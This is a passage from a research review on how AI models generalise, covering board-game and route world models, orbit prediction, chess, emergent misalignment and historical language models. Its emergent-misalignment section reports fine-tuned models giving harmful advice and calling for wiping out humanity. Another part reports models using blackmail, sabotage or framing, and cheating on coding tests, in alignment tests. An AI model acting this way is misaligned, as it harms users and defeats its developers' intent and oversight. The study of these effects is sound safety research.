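Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but cannot teach it from scratch, and they describe their result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. In the string experiment, however, the fine-tuning data contained no compositions, and rewards on pairs were enough to teach composition.

The difference in the rewarded problems may account for this, but the experiments differ in other ways. Yuan and colleagues used a model five times larger and about 50 times as many problems. Only Krishnamurthy and colleagues penalised their model for moving far from its starting point. Llama's pretraining text almost certainly included code with nested function calls, so it may not have learned composition from scratch either. A direct test would be to reward the arithmetic model for solving two-part problems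 without showing it any worked examples of them. If it learned to solve longer problems, the conflict between the results would largely disappear.

A second disagreement would remain over how far practice in combining skills transfers. Practising on strings improved Llama's performance on number puzzles. The arithmetic model had practised chaining up to five operations, but this did not help it use the answer from one part of a problem in the next. Llama had practised through rewards, while the arithmetic model had imitated worked solutions. This difference could matter here, as it did with the biographies.

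## Do models trained on games, routes or orbits learn the rules behind them?

Some training data comes entirely from a simple process, such as the rules of a board game or the layout of a city's streets. A model can predict such data by learning the process or by learning many local shortcuts that usually agree with it. Both work on cases like those in training, but the shortcuts may fail on unfamiliar cases where the process still applies.

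High accuracy alone does not show that a model has learned the rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Researchers therefore examine a network's internal workings, change the situation it faces or give it a new task that depends on the same rule.

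### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5 or E3. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

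On new games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games. (Different openings can lead to the same board, so some positions in the test may have been familiar.)

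They then used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Here, the probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

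A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used its record of the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every wrong or missing move as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore used its record of the board to choose moves, even in positions it could not have seen.

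Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This is efficient because the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, identified whose disc was on a square 99.6% of the time but its colour only 75% of the time. Editing the network's record of the board also became simpler, because adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations was enough to flip or remove a disc. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout from lists of moves.

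A network can represent the board and still rely on shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder calculation may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves at this stage, which suggests that it used both the board and the shortcut.

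*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that describes Othello-GPT's calculations as a "bag of heuristics". One such heuristic might be that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, both now belong to that player. This is often right, but not if the move trapped discs along a different line. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks trained on Othello to write out the board. The boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks had originally been trained only to predict moves, and they had learned enough of the board to do that.

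The choice of training games also mattered. A network that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that this network usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and that its games broke down once they forced unexpected moves on it. The network trained on random games did well on both tests. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules, but the championship dataset was also almost 180 times smaller.

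### Taxi routes and detours

The main experiment in that study used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. Some networks trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. Given new pairs of places, they produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

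Vafa and colleagues designed two tests of whether a network had learned the map:

- **Compression** uses two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. Any way of continuing that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations for both. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.
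- **Distinction** uses two different situations, and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

They also added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
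|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first row suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of rides would include at least one. That is close to the 31% that failed.

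Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over others. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks' internal maps were incoherent.

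### Wrong map or wrong position?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and found that it took wrong turns largely because it lost track of the taxi's location, rather than because of errors in its map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there. They could also predict the next intersection from the current one and a turn in 89% of cases.

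They tested whether the network used this map by editing the taxi's position in the activations, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. They took a taxi one turn from its destination and moved it to another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

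The network represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true position. Such confusions are often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The signal weakened most when a taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in training were like this, compared with 5.4% in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated to reproduce the map test. Repeated detours also put taxis in this situation.

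Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. On the hardest detour test, success rose from 63% to 72%. This fixed most of the errors behind the strange map, but most of the detour failures remained.

The original conclusion holds up much better for the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one of them, and 17% in a network trained on shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths. Vafa and colleagues had reported 91% or more for both, but they used a different kind of probe and averaged over positions in rides instead of counting intersections. Shortest routes usually show only one way to continue from a corner to a destination. Random walks show many, so they provide more of the shared contexts from which, on the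 coverage account, a model learns which routes are interchangeable.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also gives information that a description of the orbit does not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict positions would learn this law.

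A network with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

To test for Newton's law, they developed a method called an inductive bias probe, which measures how a network generalises from a little new data:

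1. Choose a quantity that depends only on the true physical state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this quantity and record its predictions for other cases.
3. Repeat this with 100 different quantities.
4. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

A network that had learned to describe orbits by their physical state should make similar predictions for similar states. This network's predictions often differed between similar states and were often alike for very different ones.

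They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times. This shows that the network did not apply Newton's law consistently. However, such a search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so the network may not have learned five different laws.

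A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got much the same result.

In a small test, three general language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current models.

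### Kepler's rule or Newton's?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network began training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never learned their order precisely. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the distances that gravity depends on.

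Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs, so that it learned to cope with small errors. It predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity from its activations, with a score of 1 being perfect.

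| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and follow it, as Kepler did. With two, it had to work from the current motion. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Computing the acceleration is therefore a direct way to predict the next position.

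The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy on orbits therefore did not favour Newton's law. Kepler's ellipses apply to every orbit in the data, so they are more than a collection of local shortcuts. They fail only when the task changes, for instance from predicting where a planet will be to predicting how strong the force on it is.

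The two-position result comes from a simpler setting than the original study. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so its acceleration depended only on its position. If the sun's mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out the next one. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. They suggest that a network that represents forces would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also did not edit the network's internal representation of force to see whether its predictions changed.

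### Outplaying the players in the data

Learning the rules of a game is different from playing it well. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that imitates weak chess players stays weak. They trained three transformers on games from the website Lichess between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received the moves and results as text, without a board or the players' ratings. To get a rating, each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different levels.

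At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable move, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, where models choose moves in proportion to their learned probabilities, none of the three did.

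Zhang and colleagues proved that a model must sample at a low temperature to outperform the best player in its data, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to face any given position. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned perfectly reproduces the players' average behaviour, which cannot be better than the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote.

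Suppose a position offers two moves, and each player independently finds the better one 60% of the time. A majority vote of five players picks the better move 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 players about 98%. A model trained on enough such games learns a 60/40 split between the two moves. If it always plays the more likely move, it picks the better one every time, although each player in its data does so only 60% of the time.

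Temperature controls how close the model comes to this. At temperature T, it chooses each move with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it learned. The 60/40 split becomes about 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 98/2 at 0.1. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average. In a few positions the gain was over 5 points, which fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

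The vote helps only if players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same bad move, the model learns that this move is the likelier one. At a low temperature it then plays that move every time, whereas a randomly chosen player avoids it 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that too little variety also held back the third model. Players' moves varied less in its data than in the other two models' data, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

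Voting also cannot fully explain the result, because most positions after about the 15th move occur only once in the data. For these, the model has to draw on what players did in similar positions, so it needs some way to recognise which positions are similar. Even so, Zhang and colleagues say their results show only that a model can remove errors, and provide no evidence that it can devise solutions that human experts could not.

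*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends the idea to experts with different knowledge. If each expert writes mainly about their own speciality, a model can learn the best answers in every field and outperform any one of them overall. It can also combine knowledge from several experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone, if the training data is varied enough and includes examples of such combinations. The framework does not cover discovering skills that no expert had.

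## Why can fine-tuning on a narrow dataset change behaviour far outside it?

The networks trained on games, routes and orbits learned only from narrow data. Before fine-tuning, a language model has been trained on a vast range of text, and it can already write as many kinds of speakers, including careful doctors and fictional villains. Fine-tuning can fit it to a narrow dataset by making it more likely to write as one of them, which may also change its answers on subjects the dataset never mentions.

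### Insecure code

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned because it conflicts with what the developers intended.

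The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 that they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

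The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. The same code implies that the assistant is deceiving its user in the original dataset but helping a teacher in the control.

The effect also occurs with data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, although the reward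 was a single number and contained no description of how a villain behaves.

### Old names for birds

Betley and colleagues later found similar changes that had nothing to do with harm. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Unlike models trained only on old texts, it did this despite having been trained on plenty of modern text.

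In another experiment, the group fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. It had combined clues from separate examples, much as GPT-3.5 did when it worked out that City 50337 was Paris from its distances to other cities.

### Features for a kind of speaker

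These results suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model towards whichever speaker would most plausibly have written the data. Suppose the odds that an assistant is helpful rather than malicious start at 10,000 to 1, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to put a flaw in a program unasked. After four flawed programs the odds are even, and after six they are 100 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the flaw, a helpful assistant would include it too, so the odds stay the same. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect by raising the probability of the training answers, though it does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

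Wang and colleagues looked for such a shift inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each of a network's activations down into a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They built the set from activations on pretraining text, so its features reflect concepts the model had before fine-tuning. They then searched for features that became more active after training on bad advice.

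The most important feature is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although at that level the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

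Nadaf identified similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without using a misaligned model. He ran the same answers through the model twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless in one run and cautious in the other. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that one can remove the broad effect and keep the narrow one.

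Other evidence points to a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every misaligned model it tested.

Fine-tuned models misbehave in different ways, so a single villainous persona is too simple an explanation. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Models with nearly equal overall rates of misalignment sometimes misbehaved in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave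 harmful advice.

### Is the broad solution just easier?

To give bad financial advice but behave well otherwise, a model has to learn both a behaviour and a limit on it. The training data contains only financial questions, so a model that learns the behaviour without the limit fits the data equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found this general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. They compared the two solutions on efficiency, meaning how much a weight change of a given size reduces training error, and stability, meaning how well the solution survives small disturbances.

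Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which control how large each weight adjustment is. They looked for a narrow solution, meaning a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but stayed much safer on other questions, and found none. They tested only one model and one dataset, so narrow solutions may still exist that training with these schedules does not reach.

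The two explanations overlap, since the model's existing feature for a bad speaker may be what makes a broad solution easy. They differ on whether the implied intent of the data matters. The security-course control appears to support the speaker explanation, but it may be compatible with both. A helpful model will often write flawed code if a teacher asks for it, so this dataset may give the model less to learn.

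Nadaf tested the role of intent more directly by measuring the first weight update in fine-tuning. In 69% of 75 question groups, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the same code with an educational purpose did. However, the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and the update from harmless chat pointed more closely in the misaligned direction than the update from either code dataset. After training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The original control result did not replicate in this smaller model, which weakens the case that intent drives the effect in general.

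Nadaf found that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than merging separately trained models or variety alone could explain. Recklessness in four fields is better evidence of a reckless speaker than recklessness in one. But a narrow solution would also be harder to learn because it would have to cover all four fields, so this result fits both explanations too.

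The bird names are better evidence for the speaker explanation. A model could fit that data by memorising a list of names, and writing about telegraphs would not improve the fit. If the broader change was still easier to learn, this is presumably because pretraining had already linked the old names to their century. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also found that prior learning matters. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some snapshots from a pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer. The paper's tentative explanation is that the representations linking insecure code to bad behaviour can break and recover during pretraining.

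A third possibility is that fine-tuning only weakens a model's safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes. This explanation fits the bird-name results poorly. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. This version already showed some harmful behaviour in a few areas, but fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

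Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still disputed, because supporters of each explanation have used different models and data. The most plausible account on current evidence combines the first two explanations, with pretraining supplying general traits and fine-tuning strengthening one of them because that is easier than learning an exception. It is still unclear how much the model also responds to implied intent.

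### When good behaviour carries over

Good behaviour sometimes spreads beyond narrow training data, as bad behaviour does. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the training removed its broad misalignment more completely than its original coding habit.

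Teaching good behaviour for unfamiliar situations has proved harder. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned it on three kinds of data:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
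| the same kind of dilemmas, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was the least similar to the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. Training on it still matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data. It also gave the best overall score on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

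Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons in the answers. Claude wrote the advice data by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misaligned actions rose to 19%, although the data covered the same subject. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test cases, so it could probably already predict most of what was in examples of ordinary good behaviour. To predict a careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong, a model has to draw on more of the values behind the behaviour, and those values also apply in other situations.

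However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### What predicts the spread?

How thoroughly a model has learned the narrow behaviour is one predictor. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers and compared how often the behaviour appeared inside and outside the training subject. They converted each rate into a z-score, the point on a bell curve with that share of the area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The results then lay close to a straight line:

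z_outside = a + b × z_inside

For example, if a is −1 and b is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers 84% of the time inside the training subject gives them 34% of the time outside it. At 98% inside, the rate outside is 58%. Each pair of subjects had its own line, which was mostly the same for different models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the pressure towards small weights mainly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only if the model also learned it less well inside the training subject. This agrees with the failed search for a narrow solution.

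Restricting fine-tuning to the last three layers made the line flatter. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope b was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. In the example above, lowering b to 0.4 would reduce the outside rate at 98% from 58% to 42%. The type of behaviour also mattered. Flattery appeared about as often outside the training subject as inside it, whichever layers were trained. For a model left out of the fit, the line predicted unsafe answers noticeably less accurately than flattery, so it is a useful but approximate guide.

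How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the instructions a model sees during training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. During training, each model saw one of 15 instructions about its role, for instance that it was a helpful assistant. The closer the model's activations under an instruction were to its default state, the more the behaviour spread to other instructions. The correlation between distance from the default state and how little the behaviour spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

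Zhao and colleagues then reduced this distance by training a model to answer under a "playful" instruction as it would by default. When they afterwards taught it to cheat under that instruction, the gap between its cheating rates under it and under other instructions was about zero, down from 18.5 percentage points. For goblins, the gap fell only from 62 to 51 points, so closeness to the default is not the whole explanation. The result may still help explain the trouble with Claude. Most of its earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats, and in one sabotage test Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

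Training before fine-tuning can also affect how a model generalises from the fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values an AI should have, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values depending on the documents. The fine-tuning data was compatible with more than one set of values, just as the 12 coloured-shape pairs were compatible with many completed tables, so the earlier documents could influence which set the models learned.

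Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In a related experiment, the benefits of constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on aligned documents and models trained on misaligned ones scored similarly in realistic chat and agent tests. The misaligned documents made models behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, documents and later training, and neither has yet trained a model on the other's documents using its own procedure, which would show whether the documents explain the different results.

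## Can a model trained on old texts reach later discoveries?

A historical language model, unlike the model fine-tuned on old names for birds, is trained only on text published before a chosen date. Later discoveries should be missing from its training data, so the history of science provides test questions whose answers we already know.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. His suggestion appears in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the transcript of a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science. Hassabis would take success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. He said that existing systems clearly could not do it, and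 that one that could was still a few years away. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he later shortened his forecast for general intelligence to two to three years.

A more detailed version of the proposal, the Einstein test, has four steps:

1. The developers submit their system and its training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough that the developers have not prepared for, and collects everything people knew before it.
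3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without drawing attention to clues that only look important in hindsight.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The experts supply the results if the experiment was possible in that period.

The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it. Keeping the choice of breakthrough secret prevents developers from picking data and prompts that lead towards it. The proposal does not specify how long a system may take or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. Experiments so far have been much simpler than the proposed test.

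### Light in separate pulses

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built Machina Mirabilis in 2026 to see whether a model trained on earlier text could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text published before 1900. A modern language model judged its answers during later training. Hla's prompts supplied the observations and pointed out the assumptions that conflicted with them, so the model did not have to find the problem itself.

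One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were a continuous wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons but not more energetic ones, and light below a certain frequency releases none. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. The most energy an electron can leave with is

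h × f − W

where f is the frequency of the light, h is a constant and W is the energy needed to free the electron. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves 0.8 for the electron. A packet of deep red light carries only about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons however bright it is.

In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*, 张 (2026) writes that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's packets but lacks the link between energy and frequency that explains the observations. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, so the idea of light as separate pieces was also much older than 1900. Hla himself believes the model was probably repeating plausible words. 张 also reports that it failed most of the time and usually just imitated the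 wording of old texts.

Hla also gave the model the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. A physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as on Earth, and cannot tell whether the cause is acceleration or gravity. A beam of light crossing the elevator would seem to bend, because the floor rises while the beam travels. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. The model did not develop a theory of gravity from the thought experiment.

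### A model from 1930 writes Python

The largest historical model with published results is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test because general relativity was already 15 years old. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

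A "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained on web text, did better on average than the model trained on old texts. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models scored similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Programming is certainly newer than the corpus, so it can test whether a model can go beyond its training texts. Levine and colleagues showed historical models of various sizes a few Python functions, then gave them 100 attempts per exercise to write others from HumanEval, a set of short exercises. The historical models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt.

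Talkie gave its most interesting answer when it had to write the decoder for a cipher. The prompt contained the encoder, which moves each letter of a word five places along the alphabet. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the encoder adds 5 and takes the remainder after dividing by 26, so x (23) becomes 28, which leaves 2, the number of c. Talkie copied the encoder's line and changed the plus sign to a minus sign. Its decoder turns 2 into −3, which Python's remainder operation converts back to 23, the number of x.

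Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model had presumably learned from old books that subtraction undoes addition, and it applied this in a notation it had seen only in the prompt. This is recombination as this report uses the term, with the prompt supplying the new part, as it did for "purple circle". But one correct answer in 100 attempts counts as a success, so the model may have changed the sign only rarely. It would be useful to know whether it made this change more often than other small edits that leave the decoder wrong, such as replacing the 5 with a 6.

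### Surprised by the future

Levine and colleagues also measured how unexpected later events were to talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and computed

surprise = −log₂(p) / number of bytes

where p is the probability the model gives to a description. In English, a byte is roughly one letter. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

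Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. The talkie base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before the cutoff and 1.61 on events after it. For a 50-letter description, that difference makes a later event about 10 million times less probable than an earlier one.

This is good evidence that the cutoff had a large effect, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can anticipate anything. A sentence about a moon landing may be surprising because of the event or because of words such as "astronaut". In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) measured the effect of vocabulary in Polish models trained on text from 1800 to 1918. He put older and newer words into matching sentences. For the largest model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the newer words than for the older ones, a gap that modern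 Polish models did not show. Unfamiliar words could therefore account for much of the surprise measured in talkie.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, in summer 2026. It does not seem to have appeared. In mid-September, they still had the same plan on their website, with no new date.

### How later knowledge gets in

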